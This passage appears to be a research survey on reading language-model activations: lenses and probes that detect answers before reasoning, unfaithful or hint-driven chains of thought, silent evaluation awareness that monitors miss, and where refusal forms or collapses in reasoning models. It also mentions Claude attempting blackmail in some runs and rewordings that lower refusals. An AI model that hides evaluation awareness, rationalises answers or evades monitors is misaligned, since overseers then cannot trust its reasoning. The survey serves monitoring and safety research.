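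In another example, a user wrote that their pain was gone after taking Tylenol. When the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the readout showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" before the end of the message. When the dose was 1,000 mg, a standard amount, it showed "safely", "safe" and "maximum". A monitor that treated danger words as signs of bad intent would flag the model for detecting the overdose.

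Telling a model to avoid a concept can make the concept appear in the readout. When researchers told Claude to ignore a concept while copying a sentence, the concept appeared less often than when they told Claude to think about it, but more often than when they gave no instruction about it. A system prompt that forbids discussing poisons could therefore make "poison" appear in the readout.

The way a model's output changes when a concept is removed gives some information about what the concept was for. If removing "poison" makes the model comply, the concept was supporting a refusal. Similarly, removing test-related concepts led Claude to attempt blackmail in some runs. If the model was already complying and removing "poison" makes its instructions less dangerous, the concept was contributing to the harm. This would not prove that the model intended harm, because a model also needs the concept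 of poison to give harmful advice by mistake.

Better evidence would show the model choosing its steps to suit a goal. Gurnee and colleagues give a harmless example. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude planned to end the next line with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they replaced the planned word with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead, so the planned word had influenced the word before it. The equivalent test for a suspected unsafe goal would be to replace the goal and check whether the earlier steps change to serve the new one.

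### When the readout shows nothing

Failing to find "poison" doesn't rule out a plan, because some computation leaves no trace in the Jacobian lens even when the model clearly has the information. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to continue passages with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters. Claude broke its lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout, and swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When they asked Claude for the length of a line, number words appeared at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

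They call this kind of processing automatic and warn that enough reinforcement in training could make a harmful behaviour automatic too. The lens might then miss the behaviour as it happens, even if the model could describe it when asked.

The lens can miss concepts that have no one-token name, and it can also miss a concept that the model represents differently from the corresponding word. Swaps between number words often failed in Claude, and the lens showed those words only weakly even before the swap. Either Claude calculates with small numbers without using the part of its activations that the lens can read, or its working representation of a number does not match the lens vector for the word. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

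Information may also be at another token. In Mazaheri's experiments, the clues to a passage's language were in the passage, but the readout was at the end of the question. Attention made the language readable there only in the middle layers. The activation at layer 39 carried at least 17 times as much transferable information about the language as any layer below that range. When the task did not require the language, this concentration was about seven times weaker. An analyst who read only the last token, or only the early layers, could miss information available elsewhere.

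In looped models, a lens aimed at the last loop may miss content in earlier ones. Wang and Reid studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times for each token. A Jacobian lens aimed at the end of the last loop showed only punctuation during the first three loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful concepts from the second loop onward, so the first lens had missed content in the second and third loops.

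In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested how often tools miss a known internal state. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a prompt as an evaluation, while leaving both the symbol and the recognition out of its reasoning. The symbol served as a label for each answer. They tested ten linear probes, 22 ways of scoring the Jacobian lens, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. All of these tools came from the original Qwen model and read activations from before the symbol appeared, and none reliably predicted it.

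This is evidence against relying on silent readouts, but the label is imperfect. On HarmBench, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers, and in 94.3% when the system prompt also described the interaction as an evaluation, which supports the claim that the symbol tracks recognition of evaluations. But on a test of misbehaviour by AI agents, the same system prompt statement produced the symbol only 0.4% of the time. If the model sometimes recognised an evaluation without adding the symbol, even a perfect detector would have scored poorly. The training may also have changed how the model represents evaluations, which would put tools built on the original model at a disadvantage.

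Failure to detect something in a model is stronger evidence that it is absent when the same tool has detected it in a similar case. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses the Jacobian lens to look for signs that a model internally represents a statement as false, even if its output doesn't show this. In the original model, false statements produced a clear signal. In a model trained to accept facts marked with a special tag in the prompt, tagged false statements looked like true ones under the lens. Because the lens had worked on the original model, the missing signal is some evidence that the trained model did not internally represent the tagged statements as false. But the researchers fitted the lens to the original model, so training could instead have changed how the model represents falsehood in a way the lens doesn't detect.

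## When the answer forms relative to the written steps

Suppose a model writes 500 tokens of reasoning about a multiple-choice question and then answers "B". Researchers can look for the layer at which "B" became the leading candidate while the model was producing that letter. They can also look for the point in the 500 tokens at which the activations first indicated that "B" would be the final answer. Researchers use "commitment" for both, but only the point in the text is relevant to whether the written steps contributed to the answer.

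### The layer where a prediction settles

*The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on four-option questions, which they had to answer immediately with a letter. It used the logit lens to rank the four letters at every layer. The hard decision layer is the layer where the model's eventual choice rises most steeply in this ranking, averaged over 100 questions.

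The answer emerged 56% of the way through Llama's layers, 63% in Mistral, 69% in Qwen and 80% in Granite. For each model, it emerged at the same layer on at least three of the four datasets. In Qwen, on a test of everyday knowledge, the lens picked the correct letter for 26% of questions before layer 25 and for 87% from that layer on, compared with 86% at the last layer.

Some layer will always show the steepest rise, so the evidence for a real decision point is the jump's consistency and size. That evidence depends on the logit lens, which can miss information that earlier layers hold in different coordinates. The model may also have identified the right answer earlier and only converted it to a letter at this depth. When the researchers labelled the options with Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy rose more gradually, from 27% before the decision layer to 57% after it and 77% at the last layer.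 None of the models wrote any reasoning, so the study does not show when an answer forms relative to written steps.

### Reading the answer before the text states it

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, addressed that question in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They cut each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's final choice from what came before the cut, using three methods:

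- An attention probe gives each token so far a learned weight, combines the activations from one layer accordingly and predicts one of the four options.
- Forced answering ends the reasoning at the cut and makes the model choose immediately.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the partial reasoning and reports which option it favours. The researchers told it not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text did not yet lean towards an option.

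On MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well from the start of the reasoning, while the text monitor matched them only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues quantified the contrast by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on. Their performativity rate is the difference between the accuracy slope for the probe, or for forced answering, and the slope for the monitor. A rate near zero means that information about the answer appeared in the activations and the text at the same pace.

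| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is clear for DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, whose rate on hard questions is still about half its rate on easy ones. Part of the gap on easy questions also arises because the monitor was instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. A reader free to use its own knowledge could often answer an exam question without seeing any reasoning.

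The probe averaged 88% over all positions on DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, while an identical probe trained on random labels reached 28%, close to guessing, so the probe did not simply learn to answer the questions itself. As with the harm probes, a single token was not enough. A linear probe that read one token at a time reached only 32%, even though the model often seemed to have the answer from the start.

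Probes found less evidence of an early answer in smaller models. For versions of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen models, the best probe averaged 55% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 73% on the 32-billion-parameter one. Boppana and colleagues suggest that small models can recall fewer answers directly and have to work out more of them in writing. The trend is only rough, because many of the probes for the two largest distilled models failed to train well.

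### Problems that models solve on the page

Arithmetic allows a stricter test because researchers can choose problems that are hard to answer by recall. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used chains of small sums, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?". To find A, the model has to work out C and then B. They trained a separate linear probe for every variable, layer and token position, using 10,000 problems, and tested the probes on 2,000. No sum appeared in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising results.

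The table shows the best accuracy any probe reached on this type of problem in Qwen2.5-7B, before and after the model began reasoning.

| Variable | Sums needed to find it | Before the reasoning | During the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A (the answer) | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

Accuracy usually rose a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. Nine models from four families showed the same pattern on a two-step version of the task. When a problem included a sum that the answer did not require, the sum's result could never be read with more than 44% accuracy, so the model seems to have computed only what was necessary.

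Kudo and colleagues then copied activations from one problem into another, one equation and four layers at a time. Changing the activations in the written steps changed the final answer, while changing those in the problem statement had little effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, this held even for the sum whose result the probes could partly read before the reasoning began. The model apparently made an early estimate but calculated the value again when it wrote the step. In some other model families, the problem statement had a weak influence on that step.

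The researchers held the written text fixed during these tests, so they measured only the direct influence of the activations, not how an early estimate might have changed what the model wrote. The models also followed worked examples in a rigid format and solved almost every problem, so a model writing freely about a messier question might behave differently.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found a similar gap between the information probes can read and the information the model uses in Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Probes could read the carried digits in long additions both at the end of the prompt and partway through the reasoning. But in 64 attempts, copying activations from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the answer that the changed carry implied. Dalton notes that the interventions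 may have targeted the wrong place.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range, with 12 tasks from everyday knowledge to logic puzzles. Their method, Tele-Lens, trains a small network for each layer to predict the final answer, one of the next eight tokens, or the length of the reasoning from a single activation. They applied it to Qwen3-32B and to a smaller Qwen model that they had trained on the 12 tasks.

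In the Parity task, the model must determine whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. It counts through the digits in writing, and the last one can change the answer. After the second-to-last digit, Tele-Lens gave the correct answer a probability of 51% in both models. After the last digit, that probability rose to 94% in Qwen3-32B and 97% in the smaller model. Tele-Lens also predicted the length of the reasoning poorly, except on tasks where that length depends directly on the length of the question.

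Knowledge questions were again different: Tele-Lens could partly read the final answer from the first few tokens. These early readings were less accurate than the model's answers when it had to reply without reasoning, and Xu and colleagues conclude that they reflect a vague impression rather than a finished plan. But Tele-Lens reads one activation at a time, and Boppana and colleagues found that such probes miss most of what an attention probe can read, so the early impression may be more definite than it appears. The Parity result is not open to the same objection, because the same readout succeeded one digit later.

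Xu and colleagues also let the model skip its reasoning whenever the early reading was confident. Qwen3-32B skipped it on 16.2% of everyday-knowledge questions and 12.4% of MMLU questions, but on 1.2% of GPQA questions and no Parity problems. Its average accuracy over all tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points.

The studies agree that a model's answer is readable early when the model can recall it, and late when the model has to build it from intermediate results. Kudo and colleagues note the same difference in earlier work by Kyle Cox, where a probe on the prompt could predict answers about sports but struggled with logical deduction.

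### The next word or the final answer

A probe for the final answer can also succeed just by detecting the letter the model is about to write. Just before a model writes "B", its activations must contain whatever produces that letter. If "B" is also the final answer, the probe will be correct whether or not the model has already computed that answer.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated these possibilities with a puzzle in which the model discusses several candidates by name. They examined the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the upcoming name and another of the same kind to predict the final answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time (chance was about 23%) and the second 22.1% (chance was about 19%). A Llama model gave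 similar results. The final answer became readable only as the model approached writing it, with accuracy rising from 18% sixteen tokens before the answer to 86% one token before.

The result did not carry over to exam questions. On 467 MMLU questions, Han and colleagues used a probe on Qwen3-8B that combined all the tokens so far. The final answer was about 40 percentage points easier to read than the next candidate, after subtracting the chance level for each. The model, task and probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so the researchers could not say which difference mattered.

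This exam result fits Boppana and colleagues' findings. At the start of their MMLU-Redux traces, the model was usually not about to name an option, and forcing it to answer, which requires no probe, gave similar results. A probe is more likely to be detecting an upcoming word when its accuracy jumps mid-text, where the model is discussing one candidate after another.

### From an early answer to reasoning for show

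Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing that confidence. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability of more than 90% before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same.

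Written reasoning is for show only if the answer forms early and the written steps could not have changed it. Someone who guesses at once that 17 × 24 is 408 may still multiply it out. An observer who read the guess from their mind would predict the final answer correctly, but the multiplication was still a real check because it could have exposed a mistake.

Another of Boppana and colleagues' examples supports this reply. They asked DeepSeek-R1 for the output of a print command in Python 3. The probe predicted the answer that would have been right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model reviewed the options. At step 38, the model compared the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed too. A reader who stopped when the probe reached 90% would have wrongly assumed that the remaining steps were padding.

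The probe's confidence was also well calibrated, so predictions made with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. Even at high confidence, the answer could therefore still change. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU-Redux once the probe reached 95% confidence, they saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Most of the text they cut had no effect on the answer. The small loss of accuracy suggests that some of it did, although probe errors could also explain the loss.

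Phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider" are some evidence of real uncertainty, because they appear less often when the model is confident. If models only pretended to check their answers, these phrases should be equally common either way. Boppana and colleagues compared traces in which the probe's confidence never fell below 90% with all the others. In DeepSeek-R1, changes of course appeared in 2.0% of steps in the confident traces and 4.5% of steps in the rest. In GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. The phrases do still appear in confident traces, and the researchers found no consistent link between their timing and shifts in the probe's confidence.

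The comparison also relies on hindsight. The confident group (215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces) contains only traces in which the probe's prediction stayed steady, so these traces could not have been identified at the start.

Interventions provide stronger evidence that an early state sometimes determines the outcome. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether reasoning models would call an external tool. A linear probe on the activations predicted the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations along the corresponding direction reversed the decision in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

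*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports the same for answers to questions. Steering along a direction found before the reasoning began changed models' answers. Some models then invented facts to support the wrong answer, and others drew conclusions that did not follow from what they had written. Steering can push a model harder than its own early guess would, so these experiments show that a fixed conclusion can shape the written reasoning, but not how often this happens without steering.

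A direct test of whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning would be to change a step and check whether the answer changes, as Concept Walk did for playlist requests. Applying this test to traces in which a probe is confident from the start would separate answers the model was still checking from those it would have given regardless of the written steps. Being able to read an answer early shows only that the text may lag behind the model's current best guess.

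### Answers that come from a hint

Reasoning can also mislead by leaving out the reason for an answer. To create such cases, Mirtaheri and Belkin (*Catching rationalization in the act*, 2026) gave models the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's supposed opinion, an answer already filled in as the model's own, or a tag in the prompt marking one option as correct. They tested Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks.

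The researchers labelled a model's reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, aligned if it chose that option both with and without the hint, and resistant if it kept a different answer. For the expert and tag hints, they removed every chain that contained the word "hint", "expert" or "metadata", leaving chains that seemed not to mention the hint's influence.

A non-linear probe could distinguish motivated cases from all others before the model had written anything, with an AUROC of 65 to 82%. The researchers also compared probes with a text monitor, GPT-5-nano, on the harder task of telling motivated from aligned cases. The probe did about as well before the reasoning began as the monitor did after reading all of it. A probe at the end of the reasoning did better than the monitor, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and slightly for Llama. However, GPT-5-nano is a small model,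 and the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples.

The label is more reliable than a judgment from reading the text, because the researchers observed each model's answer without the hint. But a changed answer does not prove that the model chose the hinted option first and then generated reasons to support it. The hint could also have led the model to reassess the options and give more weight to arguments for the hinted one.

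Mirtaheri and Belkin also used probes to predict from the activations which option the hint had suggested. At layer 20 of Qwen, on MMLU questions with an expert's hint, probe accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to the chance level of 25% in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer, but probes could also recover the hint near the end when the model had rejected it.

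### VERITAS: comparing chains across layers and phases

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect unfaithful reasoning from the whole chain of thought instead of a single position. Its method, VERITAS, uses the Jacobian lens to compare chains of thought at every layer and at five phases, each covering a fifth of the text. For each layer and phase, it averages the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses, so every chain produces a grid of the same size regardless of its length.

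The researchers first looked for what distinguishes faithful from unfaithful chains in each cell of the grid. They paired a faithful and an unfaithful chain for the same question, subtracted one chain's average activation from the other's, and averaged the differences over many questions. This pairing keeps the question's topic from dominating the result.

They then compared this difference with the Jacobian lens's vectors for about 2,000 words and kept the few best matches as the cell's anchor words. On one dataset, the most informative anchor words included "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess". Words about the question and about checking were typical of faithful chains, while words about explaining and reporting were more typical of unfaithful ones.

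To judge a new chain, VERITAS calculates the cosine between the chain's activation in each cell and the vectors for the anchor words. It summarises these cosines, called alignments, in three sets of features.

**Map** records how strongly the anchor words appear in each cell. It averages their alignments, giving more weight to words that matched the faithful direction better:

Map(ℓ, p) = Σ s(w) r(w) / Σ s(w)

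Here ℓ is the layer, p the phase, r(w) the new chain's alignment with word w, and s(w) the word's match with the faithful direction. Suppose a cell's anchor words are "check", with a match of 0.3, and "text", with a match of 0.1. If the new chain's alignments with these words are 0.2 and 0.4, respectively, the Map value is (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4) / 0.4, or 0.25.

**Profile** averages each word's alignment over all the cells that have that word as an anchor, regardless of location. If "text" is an anchor in two cells, with alignments of 0.4 and 0.2, its Profile value is 0.3.

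**Dynamics** measures whether the alignments keep changing in the same direction. Suppose the alignments with "check" and "text" are (0.1, 0.3), (0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.3) in three successive phases. Both changes are (0.1, 0), so the cosine between them is 1. If the third phase were (0.2, 0.4), the second change would be (0, 0.1) and the cosine would be 0. If the third phase returned to (0.1, 0.3), the cosine would be −1. VERITAS makes the same calculation from layer to layer.

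A logistic regression, the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, combines the features into a probability that the chain is faithful. The researchers tested it on BonaFide, whose questions contain misleading hints, and on four datasets in which experts labelled chains as faithful or unfaithful. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful chains. Guessing scores 50% on this measure, even on BonaFide, where 87.5% of the chains are unfaithful.

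The table compares VERITAS with the best of seven other methods on each dataset, for activations from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The last row uses the single method with the best average.

| Dataset | Qwen: VERITAS | Qwen: best other | Llama: VERITAS | Llama: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide (hints) | 0.852 | 0.819 | 0.884 | 0.789 |
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.765 | 0.730 | 0.720 | 0.677 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.719 | 0.709 | 0.688 | 0.622 |
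| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.768 | 0.726 | 0.773 | 0.709 |
| HLE-Bio (biomedicine) | 0.641 | 0.552 | 0.621 | 0.558 |
| Average | 0.749 | 0.655 | 0.737 | 0.644 |

On average, the best competitor for Qwen was a method that tracks the answer's probability through the reasoning, and for Llama it was a probe on the last token. VERITAS leads both by more than 9 points on average, partly because no other method did well on every dataset. Its lead over the best competitor on a given dataset is usually smaller, and is only 1 point on LogiQA with Qwen.

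VERITAS is most clearly weak on HLE-Bio, a set of very hard biomedical questions. It scored 0.641 and 0.621 there, so it misclassified more than a third of the chains on average across the two classes. These figures are also imprecise because the dataset has only 161 chains from 41 questions.

Each set of features worked fairly well alone, and all three together worked best. The exact layers mattered little, since balanced accuracy on the expert-labelled datasets was 0.693 when the researchers merged Qwen's 36 layers into seven groups and 0.695 when they kept all the layers separate. A classifier trained on one of these datasets kept 88 to 90% of its performance when tested on another, so it had learned more than the subject matter of its training questions.

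The main difficulty is that, in most cases, VERITAS measured how one model processes another model's reasoning, not the computation that produced that reasoning. Ten models wrote the chains in BonaFide, and four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the others. Wang, He and colleagues then fed the finished texts to Qwen and Llama and recorded those two models' activations.

This weakens the claim that VERITAS traces how unfaithfulness develops inside a model. The activations depend only on the question and the written chain, so everything VERITAS detected was in principle available to someone reading the text. On BonaFide, even the label depends on the text, because a chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint. The text judges scored poorly, averaging about 0.58 and 0.50, but they were 7- and 8-billion-parameter models given no training examples. A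 text classifier trained on the same labelled chains would be a fairer comparison.

VERITAS may still be a useful detector, and researchers can apply it to chains from models whose activations are not public. To test its explanation of unfaithful reasoning, they would have to record each model's activations while it writes its own chain of thought.

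## Harm recognition, refusal and harmful content inside the reasoning

Researchers have looked for the point at which a refusal forms, as they have with answers to exam questions. To refuse a request because it is harmful, a model has to represent it as harmful and use that information when it writes its response. Models sometimes comply with requests that are represented as harmful in their activations, so knowing the depth at which a model recognises harm may be of little help in finding where it settles on refusal.

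### Harmful prompts at each depth

The simplest place to look for harm recognition is the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues trained a separate probe on every layer of open Llama and Qwen models. Each probe was a small neural network that read the activation at the prompt's last token. The harmful training examples were 1,000 descriptions derived from explicit images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 descriptions of home scenes with a similar structure. One harmful example describes "three hot redheads" having fun in a living room, and the harmless version describes three red-haired friends having a great time there.

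In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, the probes could hardly separate the two groups before the first layer but separated them well right after it. Detection became more stable with depth, and AUROC came close to 100%. Attention in the first layer gives the last token its first information about earlier words, such as "hot", and a few such words may be enough to separate the groups. A probe could therefore succeed at layer 1 even if the model had not yet recognised any harm.

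Across the models, Liu and colleagues found strong separation at about 50 to 70% of the depth, often with an AUROC above 90%. They also combined several layers into one detector and tested it on other datasets in six models. How well it generalised depended on the kind of harm. Its AUROC was 88 to 100% on three sets of mostly sexual or violent prompts, but only 60 to 78% on a mixed set of tweets, harmful requests and synthetic examples. They do not claim that the models use the information the probes detect.

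The best depth also depended on phrasing. When Liu and colleagues reworded harmful prompts, no single layer detected every version reliably. In Qwen3-4B, for example, early layers detected one kind of rewording that the last layers mostly missed. The combined detector for this model uses seven layers, from layer 3 to layer 31.

Some rewordings reduced refusals far more than they reduced the accuracy of the middle-layer probes. Liu and colleagues conclude that late layers can override an earlier safety signal. As further evidence, they compared activations for original and reworded prompts in Qwen2.5-7B. The cosine similarity stayed roughly constant through the middle layers, but for some rewordings it fell sharply after layer 25 of 28. However, the last layers mostly prepare the next token, so if the model is about to write "Sorry" for one prompt and "Sure" for the other, its activations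 should diverge there even if nothing has overridden a safety signal.

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad measured how far activations extend along a harm direction. Mohammad found this direction at each layer using linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates the averages of two groups relative to the spread within each group. The projection of the last token's activation onto this direction rose steadily with depth for harmful prompts, but stayed flat or fluctuated for harmless ones. Mohammad interprets this to mean that early layers represent the surface form of a request and later layers compute its intent.

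The curve's shape is useful for detection. A classifier with only 288 parameters, using features such as the curve's slope and the layer where it starts to rise, reached an average F1 of 89.3 on eight benchmarks with OLMo2-7B. But the rise alone is weak evidence that the model works out intent gradually. If an activation triples in length but keeps the same angle to the harm direction, its projection also triples. Activations usually get longer with depth because every layer adds to the residual stream. Without a correction for length, the curve could keep rising even if the model had finished recognising the harm in an early layer. Harmless prompts would stay flat if their activations started with almost no component along the harm direction.

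A steady rise is also compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that harmful prompts are separable almost from the start, because AUROC depends only on how much the two groups' scores overlap. If every harmful prompt scores above 1 and every harmless one below 0, AUROC is 100%, and it remains 100% even if the gap later grows tenfold.

### Where in the text refusal settles

A model that answers immediately has to decide whether to refuse before its first word, but a reasoning model can decide at any point in its chain of thought. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, first tested whether the chain affects refusal. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. Four open reasoning models each wrote five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. An automatic evaluator scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

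The researchers then compared how much the scores varied across all answers to a prompt with how much they varied among answers from the same chain. Suppose one chain leads to five refusals and another to five compliant answers. The standard deviation is 0.5 over all ten scores but zero within each chain, so the same prompt can lead to either outcome, depending on the chain. In all four models, the scores for many prompts varied less within chains than across them. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003.

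To find where in the chain the outcome is settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and had the model continue ten times from each point. For each of two models, they chose 32 prompts whose outcome depended almost entirely on the chain. One was a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning that it learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's text. In this model, the first sentence often fixed the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled gradually during the reasoning.

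Small differences in the wording of an opening sentence could strongly affect whether the distilled model complied or refused. For one harmful request, all 15 continuations of one opening sentence ended in refusal, while 15 continuations of another with a similar meaning had an average compliance score of 0.98. The same openings had broadly similar effects on a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so both models may have learned these associations from DeepSeek-R1's text.

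Training could explain the contrast with GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies before answering. But the two models also differ in size, and the selected prompts are a small and unusual sample. For the many other prompts that always led to refusal, this method cannot show whether the outcome was fixed before the reasoning or during it. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that changing activations could weaken refusal in all four models, though less reliably than in models that do not reason.

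The resampling experiment locates refusal in the text without examining the model's activations. Two other teams have tracked refusal in the activations of the same distilled Llama model. One team found a sharp drop at the start of the reasoning, and the other found one at the end.

### The first reasoning token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with instruction-tuned models from the same families, which answer without reasoning first. They derived a refusal direction for each layer from the instruction-tuned model and used it to score both models:

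S(t) = average over layers of h(ℓ, t) · v(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and v(ℓ) is the refusal direction at that layer. On harmful prompts, the two models' scores were fairly similar while they processed the prompt. At the first token of the output, the instruction-tuned model's score stayed high and the reasoning model's score dropped sharply.

To measure the drop, Yang and colleagues calculated the gap between the two models' scores at the last prompt token and again at the first written token. They divided the change in this gap by the average absolute value of the four scores. For example, if the instruction-tuned model scores 4 both times while the reasoning model goes from 3 to −1, the gap grows from 1 to 5. The average absolute value is 3, so the result is 4/3, or 133%. Over 100 harmful prompts, the averages were 189% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama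 model, 100% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 20% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

The Llama model's score dropped the most on harmful prompts, but it also fell noticeably on harmless ones. The smaller Qwen model's score stayed comparatively stable on harmless prompts and fell only slightly on harmful ones. At least some of the effect therefore comes from starting to reason, regardless of the request.

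The researchers then used the logit lens to follow refusal words, such as "Sorry" and the "I" of "I'm sorry", and affirmative words, such as "Okay" and "Alright". They divided responses to harmful prompts into those that ended in refusal and those that ended in harmful content. In both groups, the affirmative words rose in the ranking in the deep layers, while the refusal words fell. In the readouts they report, "okay" and "Okay" each had a probability of 31% at layer 30, and "Okay" and "Alright" together had nearly all of the probability at layer 32.

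These models begin the vast majority of their responses with words like "Okay", even when they later refuse. The low rank of "Sorry" in the lens therefore reflected how the reasoning would start rather than how it would end. An analyst who took it as a sign of compliance would have been wrong about every response that ended in refusal.

The same habit of opening with "Okay" may explain part of the drop in the refusal score. Yang and colleagues derived their refusal directions from attention heads that made the instruction-tuned model favour "I" over "Sure" as its first word. These directions may partly represent the choice of opening word, in which case the score would fall when a model opens with "Okay" for any reason.

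Even so, changes at this position affect safety. When the researchers made the reasoning begin with the word "Safety", harmful answers on the StrongReject benchmark fell from 37% to 4% in the Llama model and from 49% to 20% in the smaller Qwen model. That word stays in the text, so it could work by influencing everything the model writes afterwards. Adding the refusal direction to the activations at the first token, without adding a word, reduced harmful answers to 7% in the Llama model and 15% in the Qwen model. Both results fit Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the opening of the chain can determine the outcome.

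Yang and colleagues also trained a single vector to insert at the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning. It reduced harmful answers on StrongReject to 2% in the Llama model and 5% in the Qwen model. With a vector trained the same way but inserted at the start of the prompt, the rates were 42% and 65%. However, the end-of-prompt vector also raised the Qwen model's score on a test of needless refusals from 13% to 37%, so it may have worked partly by making the model more inclined to refuse in general, rather than by restoring its response to harm.

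### The end of the reasoning

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, used a linear probe trained on 256 examples to track a refusal score through the whole chain of thought. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the score rose gradually, stayed high for most of the reasoning and then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, which are fixed and include the end-of-reasoning marker. The drop was larger in deeper layers.

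Models that did well on safety tests, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop in the score as the reasoning ended, and in some cases it rose. The closing tokens therefore do not lower the score by themselves. Yin and colleagues conclude that the poorly aligned models intend to refuse while they reason, and that something suppresses this intention just before they answer.

The probe may have learned to detect harm as well as refusal, because its positive examples were refusals of harmful requests and its negative examples were normal answers in ordinary conversations. Its high score during the reasoning may therefore mean only that the model recognises harm. At the closing tokens, where the activations prepare the start of the answer, the probe may respond more to whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found a similar change from harmfulness to refusal within the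 last few tokens of the prompt.

The resampling results for the distilled Llama model also suggest that the drop may come after the outcome has settled. If the first sentence often determines the outcome, a model that will comply may have been on course to do so long before the closing tokens, and the drop would be the point at which the probe can detect this. One of Yin and colleagues' experiments counts against this interpretation. When they cut the reasoning short and forced the model to answer, the drop was smaller and the model refused more often, so the later reasoning must have contributed to compliance on at least some of their prompts.

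They then looked for the cause of the drop. The closing tokens are nearly the same in every run, so whatever distinguishes one run from another at that point has to arrive from earlier tokens through attention. The researchers scored each attention head separately:

s = w · Δh + b

Here Δh is what the head adds to the residual stream at the position of the drop, and w and b are the probe's weights and constant. A small share of heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%.

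This change in behaviour is better evidence than the scores, which depend on what the probe measures. Yin and colleagues caution that removing heads can damage other abilities, the remaining heads may compensate, and removing too many can make the output collapse.

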